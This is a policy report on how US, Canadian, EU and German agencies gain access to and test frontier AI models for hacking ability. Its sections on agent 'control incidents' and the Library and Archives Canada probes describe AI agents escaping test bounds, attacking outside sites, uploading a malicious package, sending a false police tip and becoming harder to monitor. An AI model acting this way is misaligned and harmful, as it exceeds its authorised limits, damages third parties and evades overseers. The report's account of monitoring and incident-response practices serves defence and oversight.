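CAISI had lost a director shortly before these results came out. In April it hired Collin Burns, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House removed him after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Washington Post, officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, then in its dispute with the Pentagon. Chris Fall replaced him. A testing body needs people who have built frontier models, and nearly all of them have worked for a company it tests, so excluding people for such ties would leave it few candidates.

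In May the Washington Post reported that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* presented the plans for the order as a sign that the White House preferred the intelligence agencies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for those agencies not to have early access to models that are good at hacking. He also wanted a role for Commerce, which is compatible with early access for the NSA because the NSA wouldn't have to run every test.

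A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, says the instruction came amid growing worry that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

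The story relies on unnamed sources, and a pause during a reorganisation is not necessarily a power grab. But CAISI's influence did shrink that month. According to Transformer, it played only a marginal part in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's newest models and to delay GPT-5.6. Fall was briefed on the Anthropic model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before the company took it offline, but the result apparently had little effect on the outcome. Senior advisers and cabinet members with access to the president made the decisions among themselves.

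Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the text released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he praises the NSA's expertise and doesn't dispute its new role, but asks that CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and publish "to the extent possible". He argues that open findings help outside researchers and companies build better tests. He also argues, in an appeal well suited to an administration preoccupied with China, that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek have warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

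In the same week, the House Science Committee worked on a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's duties into law so that a later president or secretary could not abolish it with a memo. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed housing it in another department, such as Energy or State, because Commerce exists to promote business and might hesitate to publish bad news about an American product.

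### Publication resumed with Chinese models

The pause on reports about Chinese models was short. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and released it nine days later, on 17 July. On 23 July it published a joint study with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts, three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also asked it to build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, but it never gained the ability to run its own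 code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the leading models achieved for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, so defenders had these findings a few days before anyone could download it.

By 5 December, however, NIST's news page listed no reports devoted to a new American model since the June order. Cairncross may have had little to do with this. NIST's earlier list, kept from 2024 to May 2026, shows joint pre-release reports with AISI from 2024, but mostly guidance and studies of Chinese models after that. Even before the pause, most of the 40-odd evaluations went unpublished. Some results for American models do appear as comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters switched off. On the V8 exploits, Mythos Preview reached 57%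 of the possible milestones, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The GLM-5.2 report gives attackers very little that they couldn't find out themselves. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build exploits in ten technical tasks. A criminal could learn from this which free model to download and how to present the job, but because the model is open-weight, he could learn the same by trying it for an afternoon.

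Foreign intelligence services would learn which company has something worth stealing if testers published results on a closed model before its release, when most defenders can't yet use it. Some details are dangerous to publish at any time, such as the wording of a working jailbreak, an exploit for an unpatched flaw, or the correct answers to questions about pathogens. Testers can leave these out and still publish scores. CAISI, for example, keeps its biology questions private and reports only how often and in how much detail each model answered them.

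When a government publishes nothing, researchers cannot check its work for mistakes. CAISI labelled DeepSeek's hacking score as an estimate, so readers can give it less weight. They can also see that GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the V8 exploits in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report a few days later, which is a reason not to read much into small gaps.

Without independent testing, a hospital or bank choosing a model would have to rely on the seller's claims, and DeepSeek's own figures made its model look about six months more advanced than it was. Federal agencies are better placed because CAISI has an agreement with the government's purchasing agency to help evaluate models before officials buy them. Private buyers have no such help, and the NSA's programme doesn't provide it, since the White House hasn't published even the programme's testing metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White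 House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

Congress was deciding on CAISI's powers and budget in the same weeks that the reports stopped. Some members can get classified briefings, but they can't quote them in a debate. Senator Warner tried to paraphrase, and his account of the Mythos exercise led to a dispute. The Federation of American Scientists objects to a system in which the country has to trust an institution for such judgements instead of relying on evidence it can check.

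A blanket pause was therefore hard to justify. The better rule would be to publish results, without the dangerous details, for any model the public can already use, and to withhold results for unreleased models until launch. The government now roughly follows this rule for Chinese models but not for American ones, although far more American hospitals and banks are likely to use the American models. The developers' commercial interests may explain the difference better than security does.

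### Joint rules for agents that break out

CAISI, the NSA's centre and CISA have worked together more easily on unauthorised actions by AI agents, a problem that none of them had claimed. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases in which agents did something unauthorised during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About half affected an outside party, including Hugging Face and the website of Australia's Medicare system. On 16 October the three agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents.

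They had to define the problem first, because in an ordinary cyber incident the computer system is the victim, but here the AI is the source. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definitions. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so gets around limits its operator set. If an outsider tricked the agent with hidden commands, the action counts as instructed and falls outside the definition. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

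The advice on preparation is based on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit any gap in their surroundings. Developers should give an agent access only to what its task needs, let it reach only approved internet addresses, and watch for attempts to copy its own weights. Senior managers should accept the risk before a run starts. To detect an escape, developers can plant canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its bounds. They should also attack their own monitoring systems, since an agent's output might contain an exploit aimed at the monitor.

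After an incident, the developer should stop the agent, pause similar ones, and keep the weights and logs that investigators will need. People should verify the main facts and use models from a different family to cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family might share the agent's faults. If the incident happened in training, the agencies ask for a recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect, because punishing only the escapes that developers notice could teach a model to hide later ones.

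The agencies had to divide responsibility for receiving reports. Companies must report certain cyber incidents to CISA by law. They can also voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to both CAISI and the NSA's centre, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. This avoided a choice between the two rivals, and it means that a civilian body will see the same voluntary reports as the NSA. The June order doesn't guarantee such shared access for tests of covered models.

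In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that the practices are written for developers and offer little to the organisations that the agents break into. His company sells security services to such organisations, but his examples support the complaint. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. Under the practices, developers should inform those affected and tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, but the practices are voluntary and set no enforceable deadline. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

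NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly adding a separate part on AI that misbehaves without any attacker, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The work grew out of a May workshop of more than 400 people, where participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can react. Guidance of this kind suits a standards agency, and it did not reduce the NSA's role. NIST and the NSA have yet to show that they can cooperate as well when they disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous.

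## Canada: access through the Cyber Centre

Canada has leading AI research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton but no company that builds frontier models. Its government therefore can't ask a domestic developer for early access to a model, as Washington did with OpenAI. In spring 2026 it depended on Anthropic, an American company, for any use of Claude Mythos Preview. It got access in June through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre). Officials presented Mythos as a tool for finding flaws in Canadian systems and did not mention testing how dangerous the model was.

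### Seven weeks from meeting to access

A Bank of Canada group that includes the finance department and the major banks discussed Mythos on 10 April, three days after Anthropic announced the model (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic*). Departmental officials were due to meet the company on the evening of 13 April, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, met its executives the next day.

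Osman and Hemmadi (2026) report in *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* that no Canadian department or company was on the access list at that point. Solomon wouldn't tell them whether he had asked for the model. The executives also briefed him on when they would report a user to the authorities, a sensitive subject in Ottawa because OpenAI hadn't immediately reported messages between the Tumbler Ridge shooter and ChatGPT.

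After the meeting, Solomon was confident that Canada's institutions and security systems could withstand any threat from Mythos, citing the abilities of the Cyber Centre and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. But he had been just as confident beforehand, and no Canadian body was known to have tried the model. His confidence also went beyond the best public evidence at the time, AISI's test, which had not shown whether Mythos could beat well-defended systems. He supported Anthropic's decision to let defenders use the model first, calling it "the responsible path" in a statement quoted in Global News' *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (2026).

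On 2 June Solomon told reporters that the government had joined Project Glasswing and had access to Mythos through the Cyber Centre. He said he couldn't say which companies had it. Canada joined as part of Anthropic's general expansion of the project that day, so it's hard to tell how much Solomon's talks contributed. In India, by comparison, a senior official told The Indian Express that two agencies had requested access to the model so they could look for flaws in critical infrastructure such as banking and power.

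The newspaper also quoted Anthropic as saying that every new member had to meet its security requirements before getting access, which meant that a private company was setting security conditions for an agency that protects state secrets. Global News wrote that Canada had "signed onto" the project, which suggests that it accepted some terms. Solomon didn't describe them in his announcement, and neither did the Cyber Centre when it confirmed its participation three weeks later.

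### The minister who announced it and the minister in charge

The Cyber Centre staff who use the model answer to the defence minister, David McGuinty, rather than to Solomon, because the centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). CSE's AI strategy lists the five parts of the agency's mandate: foreign intelligence, cyber security, active cyber operations, defensive cyber operations, and technical and operational help for other federal bodies. CSE could probably examine a commercial AI model as part of its cyber security work, but nothing on the list explicitly gives it that job, whereas Trump's June order explicitly gave it to the NSA.

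Some of CSE's work requires a ministerial authorisation, which lasts a year, according to Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). For cyber security work, an independent Intelligence Commissioner must also approve the authorisation before the work can begin. In the year to March 2026, the commissioner approved one authorisation to help protect federal institutions and five to help protect non-federal institutions. If the Cyber Centre wanted to run Mythos inside a power company's network, it might need McGuinty's authorisation but wouldn't need Solomon's.

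Solomon is responsible for AI policy and for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a research body separate from the American CAISI, which has the same initials. The government plans to spend C$50 million on expanding the institute, including its technical research, model evaluations and monitoring of new risks, according to Mondaq's *Canada's AI For All Strategy*. Canada has therefore given one body the job of evaluating models and another access to Mythos. The national AI strategy, published on 4 June, promises partnerships with security and intelligence agencies, but these are meant to speed up the testing and use of Canadian technologies.

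It is also unclear who settled the terms with Anthropic. Solomon and departmental officials held the publicly announced meetings, but the Cyber Centre says it deals directly with AI vendors. Neither Solomon nor the Cyber Centre said in June who would receive the results. The owner of a faulty system and the maker of the software would need the results first. The Cyber Centre can already reach many owners through its threat notification system, which has 1,363 subscribing organisations and sent more than 97,000 notices in the year to March 2026.

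South Korea has put the two jobs closer together. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which joined Glasswing in the same expansion, is a civilian body under the science ministry, which also leads on AI policy. CPO Magazine reported that Samsung and the phone company SK Telecom had confirmed they were joining too, so the public knows more about who has the model in South Korea than in Canada. KISA mainly serves companies and the public, while South Korea's intelligence service looks after government networks, so KISA is better placed than the Cyber Centre to help a phone company but worse placed to scan a ministry's networks.

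Australia divides the work much as Canada does. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence agency that includes the national cybersecurity agency, answers to the defence minister, while AI policy belongs to the industry portfolio. A minister in that portfolio who wanted a frontier model assessed would have to go through a colleague's agency, as Solomon does.

### Using Mythos and assessing it

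Solomon said the new access would help Canada's defenders "better understand vulnerabilities, test systems responsibly" and protect government services and critical infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. These uses all concern testing Canadian systems. To assess Mythos itself, the Cyber Centre would have to run structured tests on it, as AISI did, but neither Solomon nor the Cyber Centre described any such work in June. The Cyber Centre came closest when it promised to assess new capabilities that could strengthen Canada's defences, which means finding out whether a tool is worth using.

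The Cyber Centre is well suited to using the model. It responded to 3,216 incidents in the year to March 2026, including 1,528 in the federal government. It detected 2,282 of the total itself. It also knows the harm an undiscovered flaw can do. In July 2025 Microsoft disclosed several zero-days in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, and the Cyber Centre found that attackers had in some cases been exploiting them for weeks. A defender who finds such a flaw first can warn the maker before anyone is attacked.

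CSE also has specialists who can check what a model finds. In the same year, its Vulnerability Research Centre worked with a laboratory at the Royal Military College, which led to the disclosure of three flaws to companies such as Microsoft and Netgear. Three is a reasonable number for careful research by hand, but Mythos may produce hundreds of findings, and someone has to separate the real ones from the false alarms.

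CSE assesses AI models in the sense that its researchers have built datasets for checking how a model behaves before the agency or its partners use it. CSE needs these checks for projects such as a tool that translates more than 200 languages. The annual report covers the period to 31 March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it doesn't show whether CSE later ran similar checks on that model.

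The agency's AI strategy, also written before Mythos, distinguishes AI safety from AI security. Safety means that a system works as its developers intended and causes no unintended harm, while security concerns the risks from compromised AI systems. But a model that works as intended and hasn't been compromised could still help a criminal break into a bank. The strategy covers this danger separately, under a commitment to understand and counter malicious uses of AI. That commitment gives CSE a reason to study models like Mythos as sources of threats, though not as products it must judge. Parts of the strategy are now out of date, including its claim that language models "have no concept of numeracy".

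Canada has relied on British evidence of what the models can do. The Cyber Centre's guidance on frontier AI cites the NCSC's account of a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The models did much worse in this simulation than on simpler targets, but the newest were the first to make consistent progress, and some found approaches that the designers hadn't expected.

On 13 October Solomon was in London to renew a 2024 partnership on AI security. The two countries agreed to hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them, and to send sensitive reports through intelligence channels, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Getting results from AISI is probably the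 cheapest way for Canada to learn what a new model can do, but it works only while AISI has access to the model.

### Advice for everyone else

Most Canadian organisations will never use Mythos, so for them the Cyber Centre's advice matters more than its access to the model. Its guidance describes frontier AI as both a danger and a tool. The Centre warns that the models can link many steps of an attack, learn from failed attempts and try again, and use public information to write convincing messages to particular people over a long period.

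The guidance recommends that organisations protect their most valuable systems first, by isolating them from the rest of the network and restricting suppliers' remote access. It also recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead of signatures (recognisable traces of earlier attacks), because a model can produce code that nobody has seen before. Under its "zero-trust" approach, a system checks every request afresh, including those from an organisation's own AI agents.

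The Cyber Centre advises testing updates less before installing them, but a faulty update can shut down the systems it was supposed to protect. A hospital may reasonably accept that risk for a web server but not for the machines in its operating theatres. The Cyber Centre also recommends defensive AI tools, saying they can keep pace with AI attacks, but it gives no test results to support this.

On 24 June, the day it confirmed that it was part of Glasswing, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged Canadian organisations to act, following a joint warning from the Five Eyes cyber agencies. It said that AI was in some cases cutting the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours. It also warned of risks inside organisations, such as employees using unapproved AI tools or entering sensitive data into them. Most of the advice was familiar: install updates promptly, use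 strong authentication, keep logs in one place, replace unsupported systems and practise for an incident. Rajiv Gupta, the head of the Cyber Centre, called good cyber hygiene "your most powerful and effective advantage".

By then, the Cyber Centre had had access to Mythos for about three weeks, but it published no findings from the model with this advice. Although the agency has good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, a count of the flaws it had found and fixed would give attackers little useful information and would help companies judge how urgent the warning was.

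### AI agents at Library and Archives Canada

In late September the Cyber Centre had to respond to a report that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, which keeps the country's historical records. The report came from Transluce, a San Francisco lab that monitors AI activity. According to Riehl (2026), in *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*, the lab had captured 899 requests to the archive's search service for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried code that probed the service for vulnerabilities. Transluce said the attack failed.

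The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) dates the attempts to 28 May and 9 June, but Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* dates the first to 8 May. Transluce noted that the tactics resembled those used around the same time in other incidents that it linked to OpenAI, but it didn't confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI's agents.

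Transluce told the government on 28 September, and the next day the Cyber Centre said there was no indication that anyone had compromised government systems "at this time". CSE added, correctly, that public websites routinely receive such requests and that these don't by themselves indicate a successful attack. Thirteen hostile requests are very few for a government website.

Still, the reply addressed only whether anyone had got in, not whether the Cyber Centre's sensors had picked up the requests in the spring or whether officials had asked OpenAI about them. The episode differs from ordinary probing because the agents seem to have tried hacking as a way to get century-old public records. An agent like that could attack any website that holds something it has been told to collect, even if the site is worthless to a criminal.

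Neither Canada nor Australia could have relied on developers to warn it promptly. Canada learned of the attempts from an outside lab 111 days after the second one. Australia, where an OpenAI agent did get into a national health system, heard from OpenAI after 84 days.

### Should Canada build its own?

Jon Ferguson, a vice-president at the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, thought Mythos might be "more clever marketing than a technological revolution", in BetaKit's paraphrase. But he told BetaKit that it showed how vulnerable Canada is without sovereign AI, which the country would control itself. BetaKit added that Canada depends on an American company's goodwill even as a member of Glasswing. Canada also depends on the American government, which restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models ten days after Solomon's announcement.

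When Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the national strategy on 4 June, he said that relying on foreign suppliers for computing, cloud services and data storage created a risk that foreigners could access Canadian data (Aydogan, 2026, *Canada launches 'AI for All Strategy' to boost sovereignty, create jobs*). The Cyber Centre faces this risk if it runs Mythos through Anthropic's own service, because it has to send government code, or details of government networks, to a foreign company to find the flaws in them.

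The main argument against Canada building its own model is cost. Anthropic spreads the expense of training a model over all its customers, so Canada can use that model for a small fraction of what its own would cost. Canada would also have to keep paying, because a model that matched Mythos in 2026 would fall behind within months. Spending the money instead on people who can check findings and repair systems would probably protect more hospitals, since repairs already lag far behind discoveries.

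The government isn't really trying to match Mythos. The strategy adds C$700 million to a fund that gives small and medium-sized businesses access to domestic computing power, puts C$500 million into stakes in promising AI firms, and sets aside nearly C$350 million for the research institutes. The money may help Canadian companies, but it wouldn't have given the Cyber Centre a model like Mythos in April.

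Computing power under Canadian control could also help the Cyber Centre by letting Canada run the best open-weight models on its own machines. AISI found that these models were only months behind the closed ones in hacking. Canada could use them without sending secrets abroad or asking anyone's permission, and its AI Safety Institute could test them as thoroughly as it liked. But they wouldn't replace Mythos during the months when only closed models have a new ability, which is when defenders most need early access. Canada therefore has good reason to keep buying access to the best models while it builds up the computers and staff to run the next best itself. The C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute is a fourteenth of what the strategy adds to the computing fund, but it is the part of the plan most likely to give Canada its own evidence about what these models can do.

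## European Union and Germany: months of talks before testing

The European Union, unlike Britain, Canada and the United States, has a law that lets officials demand to examine a frontier model. But its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos through negotiation and began testing it only in September 2026, five months after AISI published its first results.

### From April to September

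After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe whether they were in contact with the company. Only Germany's BSI confirmed talks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Claudia Plattner, who heads the BSI, said the talks had given her agency insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. ENISA wouldn't say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose models, talked regularly with the company but did not say whether those talks covered Mythos.

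In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, calling for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI was talking with the Commission about access to its own new model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* said Anthropic's competitors were positioning themselves as alternatives.

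Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for access to Mythos. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA was therefore among Glasswing's new members in June, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official confirmed the agency couldn't yet use the model.

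ENISA waited until September for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency had the model and was "now testing it", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI gave ENISA access to its models faster. It had already provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to the regulatory news service MLex, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

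### What held the model up

Anthropic had agreed in principle by 1 June, so Anthropic and the EU spent most of the summer negotiating the terms. The EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. A source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández that the aim was a framework guaranteeing "secure access" on the European side (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

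Giving ENISA access to Mythos was a risk for Anthropic, because anyone who stole the agency's login would have a powerful hacking tool. The Europeans, like Canada, risked exposing their systems to a foreign company by using the model. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the negotiators still had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. Under one agreed term that is public, ENISA may use the model only for defence.

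The American government added to the delay in June by barring foreigners from Mythos 5. It lifted the restriction on 30 June, but at first only approved American organisations could use the model, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It is therefore unclear how much of July and August the two sides spent negotiating rather than waiting for the American government.

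The wait also left ENISA with an older model. By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it didn't give to ENISA.

The European Commission wants the next negotiation to go faster. In July, its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promised a "European Blueprint" for access to models with advanced hacking skills by the end of the year. The blueprint would set out which kinds of organisation should qualify and what security they need, and it would encourage developers to give early notice of restricted releases. It would also cover what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Action Plan also raises the possibility of the EU buying access jointly with its member states.

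The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that the action plan has no legal force, so the blueprint's criteria would be guidelines that a developer could ignore. A blueprint would still have saved time in 2026, when the two sides had to work out the security arrangements while the model was already in use elsewhere.

### What ENISA is testing

No results from ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra appear to be public. It is also unclear what kind of test the agency is running on Mythos. The Next Web noted in September that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration ENISA received. If the safeguards are on, the agency will learn little about what a criminal could do with a copy without them.

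The day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. An agency that tests such a model for hacking ability needs a sealed environment as well as a contract, which helps justify the time spent on security.

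ENISA has since looked beyond the American companies. A spokesperson said it was testing how well models from the French developer Mistral find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). The agency's director, Juhan Lepassaar, reportedly also confirmed tests of Chinese open-weight models on machines cut off from the internet. Webtekno's Turkish report, *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*, says the agency is keeping the models' names and its methods secret. ENISA doesn't need the developers' permission to test these models, just as CAISI didn't need permission to test DeepSeek V4 Pro.

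### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or so widely used that harm from them could spread across the EU. These developers must document how their models work, and must assess and reduce dangers including help with cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of human control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. The code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to send any resulting reports to the AI Office.

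The AI Office could only ask for cooperation until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, officials can request documents and, if those are insufficient, examine the model themselves.

| Power | Article of the AI Act | Publicly known use by 4 December 2026 |
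|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | Requests in August and October |
| Obtain access to a model and evaluate it | 92 | None |
| Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None |
| Fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | 101 | None |

The first requests went out within a month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives 24 August. Some requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, which is a copyright and transparency issue rather than a hacking one.

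In October the Commission sent questions to Anthropic and OpenAI about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Commission asked how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

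Formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 4 December, however, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies to its requests.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped while their developers were testing them. But Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

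The law's limits had already mattered in April. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the Act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos on the market. Commission guidelines narrow this gap by also covering models that developers use only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. Even so, a developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself and a few partners has a better argument that the Act doesn't apply than one that sells it to everybody.

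ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through an agreement with Anthropic, and the Commission hasn't said that it used its power under the AI Act to demand a model. The Next Web therefore gives the Act too much credit when it presents ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of the Act working as intended. The threat of using the power may have helped, because the Commission had said it would seek access if necessary and the agreement came soon after the power took effect. But OpenAI had been offering access since May, before the power applied.

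### The right to test and the ability to test

AISI had tested at least 16 models by April 2026, although it has no legal right to see any. The AI Office has that right, but in late November it was still working out how to conduct "embedded evaluations", a demanding kind in which independent testers get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. Its questions were as basic as who is qualified, how long testers should stay, and on what grounds a developer may delay or redact part of their report. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

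The action plan says there is a shortage of testers and that most of the leading external organisations that evaluate models before release are based outside the EU. It includes a commitment to a call to set up a European evaluation capacity, which must cover cybersecurity, in 2027. Until that exists, the AI Office can use its own staff, a newly appointed lead scientific adviser and any external evaluators it can hire. It could probably examine a model this way, but it would have little experience, and developers would know their own models far better.

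Documents alone can't fill the gap. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling developers how to make them. This would help officials ask better questions, but they would still have to check the answers. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

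Responsibility for AI is also split among several bodies. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). ENISA, which works to improve cybersecurity, is due to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026, together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure could use it to try models on simulated copies of their systems. They would bring their own access to the models, use their own tools and pay their own costs, and ENISA would combine the results.

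According to the action plan, this platform is not for checking whether a model complies with the AI Act. The AI Office would do that, with the new evaluation capacity supplying independent tests of how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. The separation is reasonable in principle, because a hospital wants to know whether a model can find flaws in its network, while a regulator wants to know whether the developer has controlled the danger. In practice, one test may answer both questions. If a model breaks into a simulated power station, the test shows the station's owner what to repair and the regulator what an attacker could do with the model.

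For now, ENISA has the models but can't order a developer to change anything. The AI Office can, but it has announced no evaluation of its own. The Next Web described it as unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem. ENISA could presumably warn the AI Office, but the confidential terms under which it has Mythos may limit what it can share. Developers might also be slower to share the next model if they expected ENISA's findings to reach the people who issue fines.

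National cybersecurity agencies are still responsible for defending their own countries, but ENISA's access doesn't automatically extend to them. The Next Web predicted in June that member states would want the findings for their own agencies, and that banks would want direct access instead of going through ENISA.

### Germany's AI Security Institute

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council approved a national testing body, the AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). The issue had gained attention during a public debate about whether criminals might use Mythos against the German financial system, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). The German government had initially received no access to the model, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Bitkom, the digital industry's association,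 complained in its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the government did not know in enough detail what frontier models can do.

The institute is to analyse what advanced models can do, assess the risks and opportunities for Germany, and give the government technical advice. It is also meant to pass security findings to businesses and civil society and to work with foreign institutes on common standards. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed account of the plans, reports that the first phase will concentrate on the security and safety of advanced models, with a wider range of subjects to follow. The limits of that wider role are still unsettled.

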